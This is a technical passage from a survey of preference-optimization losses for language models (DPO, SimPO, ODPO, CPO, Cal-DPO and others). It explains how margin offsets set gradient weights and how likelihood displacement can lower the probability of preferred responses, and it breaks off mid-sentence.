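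Offsets do not change which margins are possible. The three margins around a cycle always sum to zero, so no scores can give all three majority winners a positive margin. With a constant offset of 1, the loss is still lowest when the three scores are tied, but that minimum rises from 0.69 to 1.31.

Offsets also cannot overcome the limits of the model class. They can change which comparisons the one-parameter model of Gopalan and colleagues gets right, but they cannot make it rank both A above B and B above C.

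Offsets that differ between pairs can break a cycle, because they contain information that the verdicts lack. Suppose each pair in the cycle has one verdict, and annotators rate A's win over B as by far the strongest. With an offset of 2 on that pair and none on the others, the best scores put A two thirds of a point above C, and C two thirds above B. A ranks first only because of the rating. In the example where 2.5 percent of users strongly prefer A, every pair splits evenly, but larger offsets on those users' verdicts would favor A, while a constant offset would leave the tie in place.

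## How does the size of the margin decide which errors are corrected?

An offset can encode how serious an error is, but it affects training only through the gradient of the loss. Each pair's weight in that gradient depends on the margin the pair already has. Errors in pairs with a small weight may remain uncorrected even though the loss keeps falling.

### The weight on each pair

For a loss of the form $\phi(m-\delta)$, with margin $m$ and offset $\delta$, the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

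$$-\nabla\,\phi(m-\delta) = w(m)\,\nabla m, \qquad w(m) = -\phi'(m-\delta).$$

The vector $\nabla m$ points in the direction that widens the margin fastest, and $w(m)$ scales the pair's contribution to the update in that direction. The hinge penalty's weight drops from 1 to 0 when the margin reaches the offset, while the logistic penalty's weight, $\sigma(\delta-m)$, declines smoothly as the margin grows. Without an offset, the logistic weight is the probability the model assigns to the opposite verdict, so a pair that the model ranks correctly and confidently has little influence.

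The table applies these weights to the earlier example, in which A is the correct answer, B has a clumsy phrase, C has a factual error and D is nonsense. It uses the scores unscaled, with $\beta = 1$.

| Pair | Task loss | Margin | Logistic, no offset | Logistic, offset 1 | Logistic, task loss as offset | Hinge, task loss as offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.711 | 0.500 | 0 |
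| A–C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.426 | 0.668 | 0.574 | 1 |
| A–D | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.182 | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0 |

The plain logistic loss puts 44 percent of its weight on the clumsy phrase, the error that matters least. A constant offset raises all three weights without changing their order, because the pair with the smallest margin always has the largest weight. If the offset is the task loss instead, the factual error gets the most weight.

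The weights also depend on the scale of the offsets. If the offsets equal $\alpha$ times the task loss, C outweighs B only when $\alpha$ is above 0.4, because the difference in offsets, $0.5\alpha$, has to exceed the difference in margins, 0.2. D outweighs C when $\alpha$ is above 3. At $\alpha = 10$ the weights are 0.71, 1.00 and 1.00, so the loss pushes equally hard against the factual error and against nonsense that the model already ranks last.

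ODPO's offset is the logarithm of the difference $d$ between two quality scores. All implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, so a pair's initial weight is $\sigma(\log d) = d/(1+d)$. This is about 0.01 when $d = 0.01$ and 0.67 when $d = 2$, whereas DPO gives both pairs a weight of 0.5. The logarithmic offset therefore nearly removes pairs with almost equal scores from early training.

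None of these weights identifies the part of a response that contains the error. *The Alignment Paradox* derives SimPO's gradient for the score of a single token in the preferred response. Its size is

$$\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\,\sigma(\gamma-m)\,\big(1-\pi(\text{token})\big),$$

where $m$ is the margin before SimPO subtracts its offset $\gamma$. A token with a probability of 0.5 gets fifty times the push of a token with a probability of 0.99, whether or not either has anything to do with the reason for the preference. If one answer has the right drug dose and the other a wrong one, the same pair weight also acts on their differences in wording.

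### Offsets that are too small or too large

An offset that is too small can leave a serious error barely separated from the right answer. For example, a dangerous answer might have a task loss of 5 and a score 1.5 below that of the safe answer. The plain logistic loss gives this pair a weight of 0.18, less than half the weight of the clumsy phrase. If the scores are log-probabilities, the model still produces the dangerous answer about once for every 4.5 safe ones. An offset of 5, equal to the task loss, raises the weight to 0.97.

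Using the same offset on every pair would keep increasing margins even where this is no longer useful. At a margin of 2, the weight is 0.95 with an offset of 5 and 0.12 without one. The effect is clearest for ambiguous pairs. When judges split 51 to 49, the plain loss is lowest at a margin of 0.04. An offset of 5 raises that margin to 1.83, which corresponds to 86 percent agreement. When they split 70 to 30, the margin with the lowest loss rises from 0.85 to 5.29, which corresponds to 99.5 percent agreement.

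Both losses train the model towards the wrong ranking on mislabelled pairs, but the loss with an offset continues to do so strongly after the model has learned that ranking. When the model still ranks such a pair correctly, with a margin of −2, the weight is already 0.88 without an offset, so an offset of 5 can add little. Once training has raised the margin to 2, the weight is only 0.12 without the offset but still 0.95 with it.

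### A satisfied margin can leave an error in place

DPO computes its weight from the implicit rewards, so the weight depends on how far the model has moved from the reference model. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is 20 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher than for the preferred one, which makes the rejected response about 485 million times as likely. The next table shows how this pair changes through training.

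| Log-probability gap in the trained model | Implicit reward margin | DPO loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −10 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When the implicit reward margin reaches 1, the pair is correctly ranked by DPO's implicit reward, and its weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.27. But the trained model still favors the rejected response by 10 nats, making it about 22,000 times as likely as the preferred one. A pair that the reference model already ranks correctly by 20 nats also starts with a weight of 0.5, so early in training DPO weights it as heavily as the misranked pair.

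Longer training may not correct the ranking either. Chen and colleagues derived the result of perfect training when a share $\alpha$ of judges prefers $y_w$ and the Bradley–Terry model holds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and 70 percent agreement, the last factor adds 8.5 nats, so the perfectly trained model still favors the rejected response by 11.5 nats. More than 88 percent of judges would have to agree to reverse the ranking. With $\beta = 0.01$, 55 percent would be enough.

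Chen and colleagues used this formula to calculate what percentage of pairs an ideally trained model would rank correctly by probability. On validation data from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and rated responses, the median over a range of $\beta$ was 99 percent for Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open chat model, while the real model ranked 42 percent correctly. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the figures were 99 and 40 percent. These gaps suggest that most of the errors remain because training stops far from the optimum, and only a few because the optimum itself is wrong. But the ideal figures may be too high, because the formula gives an infinite ratio whenever a handful of raters happen to agree.

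Accuracy is low partly because preferred responses are usually longer and so have lower total log-probabilities. Dividing the log-probabilities by length raised the accuracy of both models to 53 or 54 percent, which is still close to chance. Meng and colleagues likewise found that after DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

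### Requiring the trained model to rank correctly

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, call the region between the first and third rows of the last table the "undesirable solution space". A model in this region has improved on the reference model but still favors the rejected response. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective only if

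$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

for every pair, where $r^*$ is the true reward. This is the condition under which the RLHF optimum favors the preferred response.

The condition determines whether the optimum ranks the pair correctly, but DPO and RLHF can share an optimum even when the condition fails. If the data contain both verdicts in their true proportions, the formula from Chen and colleagues applies to both methods, whichever response it favors. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues concede that the algebra behind DPO holds whether or not the condition is met. They then argue that DPO's optimum lies at an infinite margin, but this happens because each pair has only one verdict, and it also happens to pairs that satisfy the condition.

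In measurements on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta = 0.1$, the condition failed for 45.5 percent of pairs. The reward term on the right averaged 0.20 nats, while the reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.7. At this $\beta$, an average of 0.20 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, which under Bradley–Terry would imply that judges split 50.5 to 49.5. The reward scores are probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale. If so, the violations are mostly pairs where the reference model gives the rejected response a higher total probability. Length may again explain many of these cases.

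As a remedy, Yang and colleagues add a term to the RLHF objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb E\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb E\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}\right].$$

The first two expectations are over responses that the model generates, and the last is over pairs in the data. This objective has no maximum, because as the probability of a rejected response goes to zero, the new term grows without limit while the divergence stays finite. The conditions that Yang and colleagues derive can therefore describe at best a local maximum.

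Their training loss, called CPO for constrained preference optimization, is DPO's loss with the offset

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

This cannot work with the probabilities of whole responses. For two 100-token responses with an average log-probability of −1 per token, $\gamma = 0.25$ gives an offset of about $10^{43}$, so every pair would always keep a weight of 1. The experiments with $\gamma = 0.25$ presumably used some normalized probability. Elsewhere, the paper gives a limiting formula for the same loss with an offset of only $2\gamma$.

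A second version replaces the added term with a hard constraint, which requires the trained model's own log-ratio to be at least some positive number $\kappa$ on every pair. It leads to an offset of approximately

$$\beta \max\!\left(0,\; \kappa - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

In the 20-nat example with $\kappa = 1$, the offset is 2.1. When the trained model still favors the rejected response by 10 nats, the weight is 0.75 instead of DPO's 0.27, and it falls to one half only when the log-ratio reaches $\kappa$. This corrects the ranking directly, but the constraint also applies to mislabelled pairs and brings back the length problem that subtracting the reference model's score had reduced. For example, a 200-token preferred response that starts 100 nats behind a 100-token rejected response gets an offset of 10.1. Yang and colleagues have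 not yet tested this version.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO scored higher than DPO on two chat benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and a language model judges each answer against one from GPT-4 Turbo. CPO's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, was 26.6 percent, compared with 25.1 percent for DPO. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult prompts, CPO reached 32.6 percent and DPO 28.9 percent.

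The difference between DPO and CPO was larger when they deliberately made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. With rejected responses from 20 percent of the data, the length-controlled win rate was 17.2 percent for DPO and 27.6 percent for CPO. With 40 percent, it was 16.0 and 24.3 percent. The win rate also varied with the offset $\gamma$, from about 26 percent at 0.10 and 0.15 to between 31 and 34 percent from 0.20 to 0.40.

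One control experiment casts doubt on the idea that DPO's trouble comes from the negative targets set by the reference model. If it did, raising all negative targets to zero should remove most of the trouble. A model trained this way had a win rate of 23.9 percent, compared with 34.0 percent for CPO under the same judge. CPO's gain must therefore come largely from something else, perhaps a larger offset on all pairs.

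### Experiments that vary the offset

Amini and colleagues used ODPO to train GPT-2 Large to write positive movie reviews, with 7,500 pairs and $\beta = 0.5$, and multiplied the offset by values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Rewards were highest at $\alpha = 1$, but smaller values kept the model closer to its starting point. Since the offset is negative for reviews of similar sentiment, a larger $\alpha$ lowers the required margin for those pairs and raises it only for pairs that differ widely in sentiment.

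In a smaller experiment with 5,000 pairs, models trained with the logarithm of the score difference as the offset reached a reward of about 0.8 at a divergence of 0.4 from the starting model. Models trained with the raw score difference needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward. The results were less clear on summaries of Reddit posts, where ODPO's win rates against DPO at five sampling temperatures were 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 percent. Each rate is based on 100 prompts and has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62 percent result is more than two standard errors above 50 percent.

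Newer tests of offset size also tend to favor intermediate values. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained with margin coefficients of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 had win rates of 54.5, 60.3 and 54.2 percent against DPO. The test had only 224 prompts, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

The best value also depends on the data. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes a method that gives less weight to pairs whose gap exceeds a threshold set from the distribution of gaps in the dataset. Raising the setting from 95 to 99.9 percent on Llama 3 data with small gaps sharply lowered performance and led to repetitive text. On Mistral data with large gaps, the lower setting performed worse. An offset copied from one dataset to another may therefore be too large or too small.

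A required difference in quality can also filter the training pairs, as it did in machine translation. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) trained only on pairs whose ratings differed by at least a chosen amount. Raising that amount from 1 to 5 cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6 and 39.0 percent and was highest at a difference of 3. The filter also changed the mix of responses and the number of training steps, so these results do not isolate the effect of the margin.

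### Should small margins count for less or for more?

γ-PO and MADPO treat pairs with small margins in opposite ways, and both improved on their baselines. In γ-PO, the offset shrinks when the model's current margin is small. For two pairs with margins of 0 and 4, a constant offset of 1 gives weights of 0.73 and 0.05. Changing the offsets to 0 and 2, as γ-PO does without its regularization, gives 0.50 and 0.12. The uncertain pair still has the larger weight, but its lead is smaller.

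Sun and colleagues added these offsets to SimPO and trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback prompts.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, with γ-PO | Arena-Hard, SimPO | Arena-Hard, with γ-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.3 | 55.4 | 31.5 | 37.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.3 | 31.2 | 20.7 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.9 | 72.0 | 55.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.3 | 39.0 | 59.0 | 64.8 |

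The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates with standard errors of about 1.4 points, so on that benchmark only Qwen's gain is clear. Most of the Arena-Hard gains are larger.

The proposed reason for γ-PO's gains is that small margins often indicate wrong labels. If so, γ-PO should help more when more labels are wrong. Sun and colleagues flipped labels at random and trained Mistral again. γ-PO's advantage over SimPO persisted but did not grow. Averaged over three win rates, it was 2.1 points with the original labels, 1.4 with 10 percent flipped and 1.6 with 20 percent flipped.

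MADPO gives more weight to comparisons with small margins, as measured by a separate reward model. Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and had a language model judge 1,000 new cases, counting a win only if the judge preferred the same summary in both orders. MADPO's wins exceeded its losses by 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO and by 65 to 68 points against IPO.

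Most of the gain over DPO came from the extra weight on small margins. A version with only that component had a net win rate of 80 to 83 percent against the untuned model, compared with 42 to 45 percent for DPO and 48 to 52 percent for a version that only reduced the weight of large margins.

γ-PO and MADPO are more alike than their descriptions suggest. Both weaken labels that conflict with a model's ranking, γ-PO through a lower offset and MADPO, if the conflict is mild, through a lower weight. They differ on pairs with small positive margins, and their experiments, which used different kinds of labels, do not settle which treatment is better. For γ-PO, Sun and colleagues used a reward model to choose the best and worst of five responses, while for MADPO, Rho used human judgments of summaries.

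MADPO keeps training stable by giving a fixed weight of 1 to pairs whose labels strongly conflict with the reward model. Without the fixed weight, a pair with a reward-model margin of −8 and a coefficient of 0.5 would get a weight of 54. Rho flipped the labels of 30 percent of the training pairs, choosing pairs with large margins. The gradients of a version without the fixed weight grew by orders of magnitude, while MADPO's stayed close to DPO's.

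### Better rankings and better text

An offset can affect accuracy on new pairs and the quality of generated text differently. Chittepu and colleagues measured both for Llama-3.2-3B trained on UltraFeedback. They measured accuracy as the share of new pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly, and quality as each model's win rate against plain DPO, using a larger reward model to compare the responses.

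| Training | Accuracy (%) | Win rate against DPO (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no offset | 71.2 | – | 11.7 |
| Constant offset of 1 | 71.2 | 54.9 | 11.7 |
| Score difference as offset | 71.9 | 61.3 | 12.4 |
| Score difference as weight | 72.1 | 53.7 | 11.0 |
| DPO-PoP, random comparisons | 71.1 | 62.4 | 14.2 |
| DPO-PoP, equal use of preferences | 80.0 | 57.8 | 12.3 |

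A constant offset left accuracy unchanged and slightly improved the text by one measure. Offsets that followed the score difference improved the win rate by several more points, again with hardly any change in accuracy. Using the score difference as a weight gave slightly better accuracy than using it as an offset, but a lower win rate. After a second pass over the data, however, the weight had the higher win rate, at 59.5 percent compared with 56.1 for the offset, and accuracy had fallen for both.

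With only 5,000 training pairs, the score-based offset lowered accuracy from 62.8 to 61.3 percent, but the model trained with it won 56.9 percent of comparisons with plain DPO. Accuracy counts misranking two nearly equal responses the same as misranking two of very different quality, so a loss that shifts weight toward pairs with a large difference in quality can lower accuracy while making the model more useful.

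The 80 percent accuracy in the last row of the table reflects ranking more weak preferences correctly but fewer strong ones. The gain in accuracy probably came from how often each preference appeared in training, not from the offsets. When Chittepu and colleagues used random labels in place of those marking which preference is stronger, accuracy rose slightly, but the win rate fell.

Meng and colleagues also found that as they raised SimPO's constant offset, accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell. At large offsets, the preferred responses became less likely.

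The trained model's distance from the reference model may explain why accuracy and win rate diverge. Accuracy is measured on a fixed set of responses, and the win rate on responses the trained model writes. Chen and colleagues, who measured accuracy by the trained model's own probabilities, found that the two rose together early in training but became negatively correlated once the model had moved far from its starting point. Larger offsets moved the model further in the ODPO experiments, so they can move it far enough that ranking the fixed responses more accurately no longer goes along with writing better ones.

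## Why can the margin grow while the preferred response becomes less likely?

The margin depends on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can grow while both fall, as long as the rejected response's falls more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even as training lowers the loss. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, so other responses must then become more likely, and a pairwise loss does not control which ones.

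### What a pair leaves open

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, one of which never appears in the training data.

| Response | Before | After | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.29 |
| Rejected | 0.40 | 0.05 | −2.08 |
| Unseen | 0.20 | 0.65 | +1.18 |

With $\beta = 1$ and the starting model as the reference, the margin rises from 0 to $\log 6 \approx 1.79$ and the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.154. Yet the preferred response is a quarter less likely than before, and the model now gives the unseen response about two-thirds of the time.

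The structured hinge loss would rise in this example if the unseen response is bad. Here the scores are log-probabilities, the preferred response is the correct output, and each of the other two responses has a task loss of 1. At the start, the margin shortfall is 1.00 for the rejected response and 0.31 for the unseen response. After the change, the rejected response meets its margin easily, but the unseen response's shortfall is 1.77. The loss is the largest shortfall over all outputs, so the unseen response now determines it, and the next gradient step lowers that response's score. DPO does not penalize the unseen response in this way unless someone adds it to the data as a new negative.

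The DPO loss permits this outcome but does not cause it by itself. If the logits of the three responses were independent parameters, gradient descent would raise the preferred logit, lower the rejected one by the same amount and leave the unseen one unchanged. It would reach the same loss of 0.154 with probabilities of 0.73 for the preferred response, 0.12 for the rejected one and 0.15 for the unseen one. Displacement happens because the responses share the parameters of one network.

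### How lowering one response lowers the other

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out the effect of a single small step. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. DPO moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so

$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\big(g_w\cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big),$$

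where $C$ is positive and includes the pair's weight. The margin changes by $C\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative. But the preferred response becomes less likely whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement.

For example, suppose the preferred response's gradient has length 1, the rejected response's gradient has length 2, and their cosine similarity is 0.7, so their inner product is 1.4. The log-probability of the preferred response then changes by $-0.4\,C$ and that of the rejected response by $-2.6\,C$. If the preferred response had the longer gradient, both log-probabilities would rise, which is a problem when the rejected response is unsafe. In practice, the rejected response's gradient was often longer.

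Shared wording makes the gradients similar. Suppose two responses differ in one word and then continue identically, and a later shared token has a probability of 0.9 after the preferred word and 0.6 after the rejected one. Training pushes the token's probability up in the first context and down in the second. The upward push is weak because the token is already nearly certain there, so if both contexts use the same parameters, the downward push outweighs it. In the simplified model that Yuan and colleagues analyze, with two possible tokens at that position, the shared token loses 0.06 for every 1.0 that the differing word gains, so about 17 such tokens cancel the gain.

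Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred label became more likely only when it was a single word. When both labels shared an ending such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the preferred label became less likely, and its probability fell further when the ending was longer. The measured gradients still met the condition for a rise in these cases, a mismatch that Yuan and colleagues attribute to their first-order approximation. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the role of shared wording than for the exact condition.

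### From "No" to "Yes"

Razin and colleagues found displacement even with one-token responses. Yuan and colleagues had proved that the preferred token becomes more likely in that case, but their proof assumes that only the last layer is trained. Training the whole network also changes the internal state that feeds the last layer. Each token has a vector in the last layer, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the state. A DPO step moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's.

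Suppose the vectors differ only along an axis from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives +1, which points towards agreement. A step of +1 along this axis changes the three logits by −3, −2 and +2. The logit for "No" rises by 1 relative to "Never", as intended, but falls by 4 relative to "Yes".

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on one prompt at a time to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that became more likely were variants such as a lowercase "yes". They call the first case catastrophic displacement and the second benign.

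For longer responses, they derived a similarity measure called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity):

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of each response. This is the entanglement condition with summed states in place of gradients. Razin and colleagues took sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback at five levels of the score and trained on each set separately. The higher the score, the more the preferred responses fell, and in the lowest set they rose. Edit distance, which earlier work had blamed, did not predict the falls. The CHES score partly measures length, though: internal states tend to point in similar directions, so a pair scores higher when the rejected response is the longer one.

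In their most serious result, training models to prefer refusing unsafe prompts made them refuse less often. They generated two answers to each prompt, marked refusals as better, and trained with DPO. The share of prompts refused fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Making the rejected refusal less likely also made the preferred one less likely, and the probability shifted to compliant answers.

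### What later work confirmed and revised

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect" in which lowering the probability of one output sends most of the lost probability to the output that was already most likely. The effect is stronger when the lowered output was unlikely to begin with. For example, if four outputs have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.099 and 0.001, a gradient step of size 1 that only pushes down the last output raises the first to about 0.68 and lowers the second and third to about 0.25 and 0.07.

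If the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same text, the part of a DPO step that raises the preferred response's probability cancels this effect. After the two responses diverge, their tokens follow different text and the cancellation is no longer exact. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured the result in Pythia-410M, a small open model trained on HH-RLHF. DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.9 and of rejected ones by 26.4, while the log-probability of the model's own most likely outputs rose by 5.9.

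Once the probability of a preferred response starts to fall, it tends to keep falling. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes over a set of Reddit summaries. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6 percent became even less likely in each of the next three.

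They also proved why DPO's link to the reference model does not prevent this. The DPO loss is the same whether the penalty for leaving the reference model covers all responses or only those in the data. A response whose probability is $t$ times its reference value adds an amount proportional to $t\log t$ to the penalty, which is lowest at $t = 1/e \approx 0.37$. If the penalty covers only the responses in the data, and some unseen response has at least as high a reward, the best model therefore gives every response in the data at most 37 percent of its reference probability. The proof shows that the loss allows such solutions, but it does not show which solution training finds.

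A single update can still work as intended. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applied one gradient step to each of 64 prompts separately. The preferred response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, while responses similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. The study suggests that this effect on similar responses may cause displacement when training combines many pairs.

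### When a fall is harmless

A fall in the preferred response's probability is harmless if good responses gain what it loses. In the three-response example, let the preferred response have a task loss of 0, the rejected one 1 and the unseen one $u$. The average task loss of a sampled response changes from $0.4 + 0.2u$ to $0.05 + 0.65u$, which is an increase only if $u$ is above 0.78. If the unseen response is a paraphrase with a small flaw and $u = 0.1$, the average falls from 0.42 to 0.115. The preferred response may also be just the better of two poor ones, in which case a good model should produce it less often.

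Averaging over samples from the reference model accounts for some of the fall. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of preferred responses, because their average log-ratio to the reference model is the negative of a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the reference model gives a good and a bad response 50 percent each, and training changes this to 90 and 10. The average log-probability over samples from the reference model falls by 0.51, even though the change is an improvement. But the argument applies to preferred responses only if they are typical samples from the reference model. If they are the better samples, as in this example, their likelihood can rise.

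Displacement does more damage when few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about mathematics and reasoning, where several earlier studies found that DPO lowers performance. When a correct proof loses probability, most of the responses that could gain it are wrong, whereas a request for a poem has many other good answers.

The length of training matters too. After one pass over the Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's output to the original model's in 51.8 percent of cases, so the early fall in the probability of preferred responses did no visible harm. After four passes, the DPO model's win rate was 34.7 percent. Pipano and colleagues also trained a model with SquaredPO, a variant whose penalty is lowest when a response keeps its reference probability. Its win rate was still 51.0 percent after four passes, and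 the probability of preferred responses fell much less. This links displacement to the drop in win rate, although SquaredPO may also reduce other effects of overtraining.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to add a likelihood term, $-\lambda\log\pi(y_w \mid x)$, to the loss, as SLiC-HF does. In tests by Yuan and colleagues on Reddit summaries, preferred responses consistently became more likely under losses with such a term. Adding the term also stopped the drop in refusals in experiments by Razin and colleagues.

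A model can get worse at other tasks even when the preferred responses stay about as likely as before. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, a different Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on questions about company filings, using length-normalized DPO with a likelihood term. The preferred responses kept almost exactly their original likelihood, and more than 96 percent of the margin came from rejected responses becoming less likely. Accuracy still dropped by 30 points on one task outside the preference data, choosing one of five labels for a question, but hardly changed on another, extracting fields from a text. The study had no run without the likelihood term, so it cannot show how much damage the term prevented.

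**Anchoring the reward.** Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, give each response its own target. If $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the log-ratios of the trained model's probabilities to the reference model's, their loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\rho_w - \rho_l) + \Big(\rho_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(\rho_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, this loss rises from 1.19 to 3.27 while DPO's loss falls. During training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward of preferred responses stayed positive with Cal-DPO but fell below zero with DPO.

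Cal-DPO's targets can be unrealistic. With $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred response should become $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely as under the reference model, which is impossible if its reference probability is above 0.7 percent. It also uses the same targets whether the preferred response is excellent or only the better of two bad ones.

Mouiche and Bahi compared several methods on the same data. Their own method, Gate-DPO, weakens the push on a rejected response once that response has become unlikely. The table shows changes in log-probability.

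| Method | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO after extra supervised training | 8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Cal-DPO's loss worked as intended. Preferred responses became more likely, and unrelated ones lost far less probability than under DPO. Xiao and colleagues also found that Cal-DPO outperformed DPO on reasoning benchmarks.

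The loss in *SLIME* combines a likelihood term for the preferred response with a margin term that falls to zero when the gap reaches 1.5. A third term penalizes very low token probabilities in the rejected response. With the default settings and before weighting, this penalty is 0.14 for a token with probability 0.5 and about 21 for a token with probability 0.01. It therefore discourages the extreme suppression that leads to squeezing.

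On Gemma3-4B, SLIME scored 6.15 out of 10 on MT-Bench and DPO scored 5.15. Removing the likelihood term lowered SLIME's score to 5.21, and removing the penalty lowered it to 5.74. On Arena-Hard, SLIME led DPO by 13.1 to 11.8 on Gemma3-4B and by 39.8 to 39.0 on Qwen3-4B, but trailed by 9.7 to 11.1 on Llama3.2-3B. All three differences were within or close to the margins of error. The evaluation reports only benchmark scores, not the likelihood of preferred responses, so it does not establish that SLIME works by preventing displacement.

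**Filtering similar pairs.** Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of their safety pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. This raised refusal rates by more than adding a likelihood term did. The remaining pairs mostly contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer, so they also taught refusal directly. But the discarded pairs were themselves harmful, since training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant answers, made the models refuse less.

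Filtering also discards pairs that training could still use. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that DPO gave worse results on UltraFeedback pairs with similar ratings than on pairs with clearly different ones. Its method uses DPO on the pairs with clearly different ratings, then ordinary likelihood training on the preferred responses from the rest. On chat benchmarks, this did better than plain DPO and than SelectiveDPO, which discards difficult pairs. However, the method sorts pairs by the gap in ratings, and two responses with similar ratings can be worded very differently.

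### Does a larger offset make it worse?

An offset changes a pair's weight but not the direction of its gradient. In the formulas of Yuan and colleagues, the weight multiplies the changes in both responses' likelihoods equally, so at a given point in training an offset cannot turn a rise into a fall. It can prolong a fall, because with a large offset the logistic loss keeps widening the margin even when it is already wide. If the gradients are entangled, the preferred response keeps becoming less likely. This agrees with the finding by Meng and colleagues that preferred responses became less likely at large values of SimPO's offset.

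*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already considers unlikely. Pairs with easy negatives usually have wide margins, so a large offset increases their weight by the largest proportion and can make squeezing worse.

An offset also weakens the protection from a likelihood term. With $\beta = 1$, a likelihood term of strength $\lambda$ and a pair weight of $w$, the preferred response falls only if

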